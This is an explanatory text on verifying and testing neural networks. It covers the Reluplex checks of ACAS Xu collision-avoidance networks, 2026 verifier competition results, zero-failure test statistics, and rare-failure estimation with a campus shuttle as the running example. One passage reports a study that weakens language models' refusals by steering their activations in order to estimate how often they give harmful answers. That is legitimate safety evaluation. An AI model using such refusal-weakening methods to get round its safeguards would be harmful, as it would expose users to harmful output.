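Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to check neural networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers worried that certified aircraft hardware lacked the memory to store it. They tried replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

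Certification had previously relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left gaps where a network could give bad advice. Before Reluplex, verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. On eight simple questions about the aircraft networks, with four hours allowed for each, the best of five existing general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

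Katz and colleagues then checked ten safety properties. The two that forbid "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead held on all 42 networks they were tested on. Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (a low score means better advice). The verifier proved this property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took more than four and a half days of computing and about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

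Two properties turned out to be false. The first was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour whatever they advised last, so the fault was in the specification. The second was that after advising a weak left turn, with plenty of vertical separation, the network either continues that advice or declares the conflict over. Reluplex found an input where it did neither, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. This was a fault in the network, and the engineers planned to retrain it.

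### From the network to the moving aircraft

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still steer two aircraft into each other. For example, it might advise left, then right, then left again, though each piece of advice looks reasonable by itself. Katz and colleagues left this problem open.

To extend a proof to the aircraft in motion, engineers can divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of distances, angles and headings. A verifier works out which advice the network could give anywhere in a cell. That advice, together with assumed limits on how the aircraft manoeuvre, determines which cells the aircraft could enter next. Repeating this step traces every way an encounter can develop. If no path reaches a collision, the system is safe within the assumed limits. If a path reaches one, the aircraft may still be safe, because the method treats a cell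 as reachable unless it can prove otherwise.

Engineers can also build the motion into the network itself. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers that includes such a problem, in which a network steers a drone. To prove that the drone settles down instead of drifting away, engineers use a function that behaves like energy, and the verifier has to show that its value falls at every step from every state in a region. A second, small network approximates the drone's motion, so that controller, drone and energy function form a single network. Two of the tools settled all 80 questions, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs apply to the approximate drone, so engineers still have to show that the real one moves in nearly the same way.

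### Local and global properties

A *local* property covers the inputs close to one recorded input, while a *global* property covers every input the component could receive, or at least a large set described in advance. Ruling out M1 requires a global property. M3, where small sensor noise changes the decision, can be ruled out locally around each recorded image, and an image that passes this check is called a certified input.

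Katz and colleagues tried both kinds. For local robustness, they chose five points and checked whether changing the inputs by up to δ could alter the network's advice. At the first point, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 did. At the fifth point, the advice stayed the same for all changes of up to 0.1. Proving this took four hours, compared with six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 at the same point, because a larger δ leaves more ReLUs undecided.

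Global robustness extends the local requirement to every input. The verifier has to compare two copies of the network on slightly different inputs and prove that their outputs stay close. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the proof is no longer confined to the small neighbourhood that kept the local problem manageable. Katz and colleagues succeeded only on small networks. Researchers are still looking for better methods, as in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

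Checking a property that compares two copies of a network can also expose faults quickly. The 2026 competition included 50 tests of whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50.

Engineers can extend a proof about a camera-based network beyond the neighbourhood of one image by training a second network to draw what the camera would see from a given position, and attaching it in front of the first. In a benchmark about an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, the combined network has just four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in that benchmark. Something similar might work for the shuttle, with the distance and position of a crate as inputs. But the proof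 would cover only images that the second network can draw, which may not include a pushchair in the rain.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That percentage doesn't carry over to networks in general, because the competitors proposed many of the problems and voted on which sets to include in the main track.

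The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Both also worked on an older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh with 1,378. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, although verifiers sometimes give them.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds with straight lines, but never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

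Results on individual benchmarks show where the limits lie.

| Benchmark | What the verifier had to settle | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ten properties of the aircraft networks | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 | Whether changes to pixels alter the classification | 18 of 18 |
| Small object detector | Whether at least one box still shows the right object | 66 of 72 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | Whether noise alters the classification | 160 of 200 |
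| Small vision transformers | Whether noise alters the classification | 123 of 200 |
| Networks trained for robustness | Whether noise alters the classification, in mostly hard cases | 38 of 60 |

Progress since 2017 is easiest to see on the aircraft networks. Three tools solved every problem that had once taken days or never finished, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an aircraft network. Each input image consists of 150,528 numbers, and the 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Each proof covers only images close to one photograph, so it doesn't show how VGG16 would behave on a different photograph.

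The object detector is the most similar to the shuttle's component. It is a cut-down version of YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around the objects in an image. The verifier has to prove that, whatever the noise, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. In the shuttle, such a proof would be evidence about M3. But the images are only 52 pixels wide, and the developers replaced the largest part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification easier.

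Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66.0% stay correct under noise of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A similar network classifies 57.2% correctly, and the verifier can prove that 35.5% stay correct under noise of up to 8/255. Verification can also take too long. On a wider network with the smaller noise limit, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds for 14% of the images.

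### Transformers and language models

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, compared with VGG16's 138 million, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer problems unsolved. The comparison is a little unfair because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy problems, but they had also simplified the networks by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing a standard operation with a simpler one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs because its designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

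Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are hard to verify because of *attention*. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give every other word. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The multiplication alone makes simple interval bounds too loose. If q lies between −1 and 1, then q × q lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1.

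Bounds are also looser when they ignore that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three words. The first has a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lowest values add up to 1, so they must be the actual weights, and the first word's weight is 0.2 higher than the second's. The ranges alone would allow those two words to tie at 0.5. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also seek tighter bounds for transformers.

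Zhang and colleagues apply their bounds to findings from *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out how a trained network reaches its results. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (parts of a transformer that each calculate their own weights) that seemed to detect repeated words in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences, allowing small changes to the numbers that represent the words. For the smallest changes, they could prove that the word one head gave the most weight stayed the same in all 60 sentences. They could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

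These are small steps towards verifying a language model. The larger changes that Zhang and colleagues use, 0.001 to 0.002, are by their calculation only 3–7% of the distance from a word to its nearest real replacement. Proofs for changes this small therefore don't cover replacing even one word in the sentence. The group also tried regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence in BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters. In 43–57% of cases, they could prove that the more stable of two heads kept the same top-ranked word.

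Those results concern the first layer, where the calculation is a strict proof. For deeper layers and the model's final output, Zhang and colleagues estimate one source of error from samples and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is encouraging, but part of the intended proof still rests on statistical evidence. They also have a strict formula for the same error, but on a small test model it gave values at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

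The results also weaken as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. The true share of cases with no counterexample lies between the two. Each case took about 45 minutes.

Engineers can avoid verifying a language model by placing a small network after it and verifying that network instead. One competition benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier takes a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence and checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. Some of these counterexamples may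 be points that don't match any sentence a person could write. A rewording that the designers did not think of may also fall outside the box, in which case the proof does not cover it.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes the more theoretical approach of matching types of transformer to simpler, well-understood models of computation and deriving from those models what each type can and cannot do. Such results apply to a design, so an engineer with one trained network would still need to know which of the possible behaviours it had learned.

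### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works may help researchers shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This gives a complete proof that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average, but the method becomes impractical for longer lists. Gross and colleagues therefore studied how the networks work, and found that they attend far more to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. A proof that uses part of this explanation takes about four million times less computation and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.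 A shorter proof takes about 16 times less computation than that, but guarantees only 70.2%.

These bounds are global, unlike most results about image networks. They are also unusual because they use a proof to support a claim that failures are rare. The proof shows that the network fails on at most 4.7% of inputs when every input is equally likely, without sampling or a confidence level. The true failure rate is about 0.08%, nearly 60 times lower. For M2, where the target is 0.1%, a bound that loose would be useless even if someone could write the specification.

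The bounds are loose because no explanation accounts for everything in a network. The unexplained part looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that it always does the greatest possible harm. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats looseness as a useful test of an explanation, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, but for verification it is an obstacle. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case assumptions build up from one part of a network to the next, even when the actual noise is small, until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

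## How many tests show that a failure is rare?

The claim that M2, a missed obstacle, is rare has to rest on tests. Suppose the shuttle's braking component misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of braking correctly for n obstacles in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 10⁻³, the highest value M2's target allows, the component has a 90% chance of getting through 100 obstacles without a miss and a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. Neither result would be much evidence that p is any lower. For 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a component at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

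(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p, which is the zero-failure rule. Showing that M2 meets its target takes 2,995 demands without a miss. M1, a command outside the permitted range, has a target of 10⁻⁵ and would take 299,572 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

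Passing does not make a component 95% likely to be acceptable. Suppose 100 manufacturers submit components that each miss slightly more than one obstacle in a thousand. About five will pass by luck, and every component that passes will be unacceptable.

To calculate the probability that a particular component is good enough, an assessor has to start with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p seemed before the test. In this Bayesian approach, "confidence" means the assessor's own probability after seeing the results, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that if every value of p seemed equally plausible beforehand, the choice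 of approach changes the length of the test by exactly one demand.

With the same prior, the probability that the next m demands succeed after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The shuttle takes about a month to reach 2,995 successes, and it then has only a 50% chance of getting through another month without a miss. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the failure probability as equal to its bound, because it could still be anywhere from the bound up to 1.

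A component that meets the target can easily fail the test. The component that misses only fallen branches fails half as often as M2's target allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, a component must miss no more than about one obstacle in 28,000.

### After a failure

A single miss doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. The engineers now need the probability of *at most one* miss to be no more than 5% for a component at the limit:

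(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The same reasoning extends to more failures.

| Failures during the test | Demands needed for M2 | Demands needed for M1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,294 | about 630,000 |
| 3 | 7,752 | about 775,000 |

These numbers apply if nobody changes the component after a failure. A regulator is unlikely to license a safety-critical system with a known fault, so the developers repair the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright studied this problem after discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software failed on no more than one demand in a thousand. Showing this takes 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 with one failure.

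One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less strict than it sounds. If developers can repeat the test as often as they like, even a component that never improves will eventually pass. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would need 20 attempts on average.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands since testing began. For M2 at 95% confidence, their rule requires about 4,740 demands in total if there has been one miss. If the miss came at demand 1,000, the repaired component must complete about 3,740 more, a longer run than the original test. If it came at demand 2,900, about 1,840 more are enough.

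The rule assumes that the repair did not introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. This is a serious problem for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on obstacles it used to handle well. A cautious assessor could discard the old successes but keep the old miss, and ask for about 4,740 new demands. These demands have to be new because a network retrained on the pushchair it missed will probably recognise that pushchair.

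### How far testing can reach

For a system that runs continuously, the zero-failure rule counts hours instead of demands. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to occur on average. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the same wait with ten copies of a system running at once, for a stricter requirement of a 10⁻⁹ failure probability over a ten-hour mission.

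The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system averages one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many of these systems, so a much looser limit per system would be hard to defend.

Repairing faults during testing does not avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

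Engineers can fit a curve to such data and extrapolate to the reliability they need. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed its first few bugs. According to the curve, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

Road vehicles have a looser target but still need very long tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, take the 2013 rate for American roads, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, from an earlier study by Kalra and Paddock. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years, and their software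 would have to stay unchanged throughout. One death would raise the distance to 435 million miles.

Simulation can help when demands are rare in real life but quick to reproduce. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that receives one input a month, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test. Testing it to the aviation target would take sixteen days, compared with more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. The shuttle is a fairly favourable case. If a computer could simulate one encounter per second, the 300,000 encounters needed for M1 would take three and a half days.

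The difficulty then is to show that the simulation is realistic and that the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that cheap computing had shifted the doubt to these two points. They also said that some readers had wrongly credited them with a universal limit for testing of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford.

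According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. Sampling methods that concentrate on dangerous situations can estimate the rates of somewhat rarer failures, and prior confidence in a proof can reduce the amount of testing needed.

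### What makes a test valid

The zero-failure rule holds only if the tests follow the operating distribution, someone judges every outcome correctly, the outcomes are independent, and the component stays the same throughout.

To follow the operating distribution, testers must choose each situation with the probability it has in real use. Salako and Zhao add that for a system that reacts to a changing world, a single test may have to be a sequence of inputs. For the shuttle, this means a complete encounter with an obstacle. A month of testing in July will include many encounters with obstacles but none in snow.

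A failure that the judge doesn't notice counts as a success. If the judge notices only a fraction d of the misses, the test appears to show no failures with probability (1 − dp)ⁿ, so the engineers need about 3/(dp) demands. A judge who overlooks half of M2's misses therefore doubles the test to about 6,000 demands. The attendant would be a poor judge because they would be likely to overlook the same obstacles as the component.

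Interventions create another problem, because if the attendant presses the stop button, nobody can see whether the component would have braked a moment later. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same difficulty with automatic safety monitors, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't establish that the braking was necessary. Testers have to use recordings or a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened, and the answer depends on how good the reconstruction is.

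The reactor test came unusually close to meeting all these conditions. Everyone agreed that the operator's simulator could produce representative demands and that each response could be judged correctly. Littlewood and Wright thought independence was a reasonable idealisation because real demands on such a system are far apart and the system restarts after each shutdown. Independence is harder to justify for the shuttle, which meets 100 obstacles a day, often in the same weather and light.

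The component must also stay unchanged during the test. If its software is updated in the third week of a month-long test, only the demands after the update are direct evidence about the new version. Even a valid result covers only the conditions that were sampled, and it may not hold for changed or hostile inputs.

### When failures cluster

Salako and Zhao study tests that are not independent, using a simple model with two parameters: the failure probability p, and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ).

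Clustering makes a clean test easier to achieve by luck, because the same number of failures forms fewer runs. In this model, the zero-failure rule becomes approximately

n ≈ 3 / (p(1 − λ)).

If the shuttle's misses came in runs of ten on average, λ would be 0.9 and M2 would need about 30,000 demands instead of 3,000. Such runs are quite possible if low sun blinds the camera for an hour.

Engineers rarely know λ. Salako and Zhao therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the analysis then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. In one example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successive outcomes tend to be alike and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ rises, then falls towards zero.

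Confidence falls because the assessor has not ruled out λ = 1, the case in which a component either passes every test or fails every test. A thousand successes would then be no more informative than one. The longer a perfect run lasts, the more likely it seems that the tests were too easy or that the judge could not recognise a failure.

Even a slight suspicion that test outcomes cluster can greatly raise the bound on the failure probability. In their paper on possibly correlated tests, Salako and Zhao consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% confidence bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives a probability of 0.35% to outcomes clustering, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

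These are worst cases, since the method places the assessor's small doubt where it reduces confidence most. It would be strange for the shuttle to miss either every obstacle for a month or none at all. The results are more useful as a list of explanations that engineers need to rule out, for example by spreading the tests over different seasons and routes, or by slipping recordings of known misses into the test to check whether the judge notices them. A few real failures can eventually help, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out the extreme case. Confidence also does not collapse if the system may be free of faults, but that is not plausible for M2.

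### Why a benchmark score is not a failure probability

Developers usually report how well a network does on a benchmark, a public collection of labelled examples. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a modern object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 labelled people in the images.

A shuttle with this detector might miss more or fewer than 35% of pedestrians, because the score counts people in single images rather than whole encounters. People in the same image also share the same light and weather, so they are not independent tests. And the collection's mix of weather, roads and crowds may be nothing like that on the campus.

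The mixture of situations matters because the detector's performance varies so much between them. On clear days it found 65% of people, the same as its overall score. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, and Herd and colleagues estimate its success rate there at 25%. If a tenth of a shuttle's encounters happened in such fog and the rest on clear days, the detector would find about 61% of people on average.

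Herd and colleagues also combined the results for each situation with estimates of how often it occurs. The average stayed at 65% because they used the same mix of situations as in the collection, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times higher than when they pooled all the results. Pooling counts results for thousands of people on clear days as if they were evidence about people in fog.

Testing each situation separately can take years. If fog accounts for 1% of the shuttle's encounters, 2,995 foggy demands would take more than eight years to collect. The engineers could accept a miss rate of 10⁻² in fog. This would add only 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate and require 299 foggy demands, but anyone who crosses the shuttle's path in fog would then face ten times the risk that M2's overall target allows.

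### When records leave out the kind of failure

Fleets in service produce plenty of data, but their records may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad examine a monitor in a driverless vehicle that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that the monitor failed.

Each assessor is 90% sure in advance that the monitor fails at most about once in ten billion decisions. Whether they know the kind of failure makes no difference unless the monitor fails. Suppose it makes one mistake after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence in the same bound as before, an assessor who doesn't know the kind of mistake needs to see roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions, while one who does know needs about 10¹³, a thousand times as many. If the second assessor also cannot rule out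 that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.

Better records make the claim harder to support because the method looks for the least favourable prior. Suppose the mistake was a missed danger. A sceptic could have believed beforehand that good monitors raise occasional false alarms but almost never miss a danger. The mistake would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. An assessor who sees only "one failure" in the log cannot make that argument, so the calculation leaves out the most worrying possibility even though it is meant to be cautious.

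The factor of a thousand depends on assumptions that Salako and Muhammad chose for illustration, including a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of failure. Their more general remedy, when the records don't distinguish the kinds of failure, is to calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between kinds and use the lowest result. If the shuttle's log records only "attendant pressed stop", the engineers can't tell a missed obstacle from a decision changed by noise, so they should decide what to record before the test begins.

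### Bounds from the training data

All these tests need data that played no part in training. Learning theory offers *generalisation-error bounds*, which limit a network's error on new inputs using its results on the training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose feeding such bounds into the hazard analysis of the whole system. A typical bound has the form

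true error ≤ error on the training data + allowance,

and holds with a stated probability for every network that training could have produced. The allowance shrinks with more data and grows with the variety of possible networks.

The simplest such bound is an extension of the zero-failure rule. A particular network with a failure probability above p has a chance of at most (1 − p)ᵐ of making no mistakes on m independent examples. If training could have produced any of N networks, the chance that at least one bad network looks perfect is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

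m ≈ (ln N + 3) / p.

For a held-out test, the developers have already chosen the network, so N is 1, ln N is 0, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. For training data, N is the number of possible versions of the network. Even a small network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln N is about 55,000. To support M2's target, the network would have to handle 55 million training examples without a mistake, compared with 2,995 held-out examples.

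Researchers have found better ways to measure the variety of possible networks than counting them. Kaindl and Kramer report that classical bounds do not work for deep networks. Newer bounds, based on how far a network can be compressed, still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. However, these bounds tended to rank networks in the right order, so Kaindl and Kramer suggest using them to choose between candidates. Bounds from training data also let developers train on all their data, which helps when data are scarce.

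Held-out tests lose part of their advantage if developers reuse them. If developers try 100 versions of the component on the same test data and keep one that makes no mistakes, N is 100 rather than 1, and M2 needs about 7,600 demands instead of 2,995.

Both kinds of bound assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the data behind the bound. This assumption is harder to meet with training data, because developers deliberately add unusual and difficult cases. Kaindl and Kramer recommend adding such cases whenever a bound is too high, but acknowledge that this may break the assumption behind the next bound. With a held-out test, developers can train on any mixture, as long as the test data follow the operating distribution. Neither bound would cover the week after a storm, when the shuttle meets far more fallen branches than usual.

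## Can failures too rare for testing be estimated?

A motorway version of the shuttle, with a target of 10⁻⁷ for missed obstacles, would need about 30 million encounters without a miss to satisfy the zero-failure rule. Engineers can estimate probabilities this small from a few thousand simulated encounters, either by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards, or by extrapolating from near misses. However, these methods only produce estimates, and a safety argument needs an upper limit on the probability of failure.

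### Importance sampling

Suppose one motorway encounter in a million involves a person in dark clothes at dusk, and the component misses one in twenty of these people. The probability of such a miss is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter. The engineers simulate 2,000 encounters, drawing half from the operating distribution and half from only these dusk encounters. About 50 of the 1,000 dusk encounters end in a miss.

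To correct for the extra dusk encounters, the engineers give each miss a weight, which is the probability of that encounter in real use divided by its probability in the simulation. For a dusk encounter, the weight is 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is therefore

50 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) / 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

At one encounter per second, the simulation takes about half an hour. Collecting 50 such misses by ordinary sampling would take a billion encounters, or 32 years.

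This technique is called importance sampling. In general, the engineers draw inputs x₁ to xₙ from a distribution Q instead of the operating distribution D, and calculate

(1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) × D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the component fails on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability, as long as Q can produce every input on which the component fails in real use.

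An unbiased estimate can still be too low almost every time. Suppose the component also misses one ordinary obstacle in a million, for a reason nobody has thought of. Its true failure probability is then about 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. Only about one simulation in 1,000 will include such a miss among its 1,000 ordinary encounters. In the other 999, the estimate stays near 5 × 10⁻⁸, about a twentieth of the true value. When a miss does occur, it has a weight of 2 and the estimate jumps to about 10⁻³, roughly 1,000 times the true value. The average over all the simulations is still about 10⁻⁶.

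The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Sampling from it requires already knowing where the failures are, so engineers have to approximate it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. These models generate words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The study tested five models on 313 harmful questions, running each question 10,000 times on each model. When Llama-3.1-8B always used its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 random attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

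To avoid sampling so many answers, they made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) in a direction that weakens refusals. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They could also blend the original model into the copy, so that the copy could give any answer the original might. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

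That comparison can't confirm much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no answer whose probability is 10⁻⁶. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. For one question, they estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully. When another language model reworded the question, the estimate rose to 1.5 × 10⁻³. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask in their own words. The estimates also rely on another language model to classify answers, and any harmful answer it misclassifies is counted as safe.

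### Multilevel splitting

Engineers who don't know which conditions to oversample can let near misses guide them. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study the transmission of particles, breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. For the shuttle, the simulator could record the gap between the vehicle and the obstacle when the vehicle stops, with a collision counting as a gap of zero. An encounter can only reach zero by first falling below every larger threshold, so

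P(gap = 0) = P(gap ≤ g₁) × P(gap ≤ g₂ | gap ≤ g₁) × … × P(gap = 0 | gap ≤ gₖ),

where each threshold is smaller than the one before, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The engineers simulate 1,000 encounters and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these becomes the first threshold. They copy the 100 encounters until they have 1,000 again, then vary each copy slightly, for example by changing the light or moving the pedestrian. They reject any change that takes the gap back above the threshold, and use a rule for accepting the others that keeps common situations common and rare ones rare. Then they keep the closest 100 again. Each stage has a probability of 0.1, so if the sixth stage ends in collisions, the estimate is

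0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

If the 1,000 encounters at each stage were independent, this estimate would have a standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million encounters to match that. Splitting needs more than 6,000, because each copy must go through many small changes before it differs enough from its original, but this is still far fewer than ordinary sampling needs. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), splitting works better on high-dimensional problems than methods that need an explicit formula for Q, and researchers have used it to estimate the failure probability of driving software.

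Its use on image networks goes back to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues' *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They asked how likely random noise of limited size is to change a network's decision about an image, a question much like M3. Their equivalent of the gap was how far the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the right one.

The first test of splitting used a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172. Ordinary sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion samples, and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where it agreed with ordinary sampling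 whenever failures were common enough to compare the two.

Splitting never stops on the 328 properties that always hold, because there is no failure to find and it keeps setting thresholds closer to failure without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore ended the search once the running product fell below a chosen minimum, and reported a probability of zero. All 328 zeros were correct, but it took formal verification to establish that.

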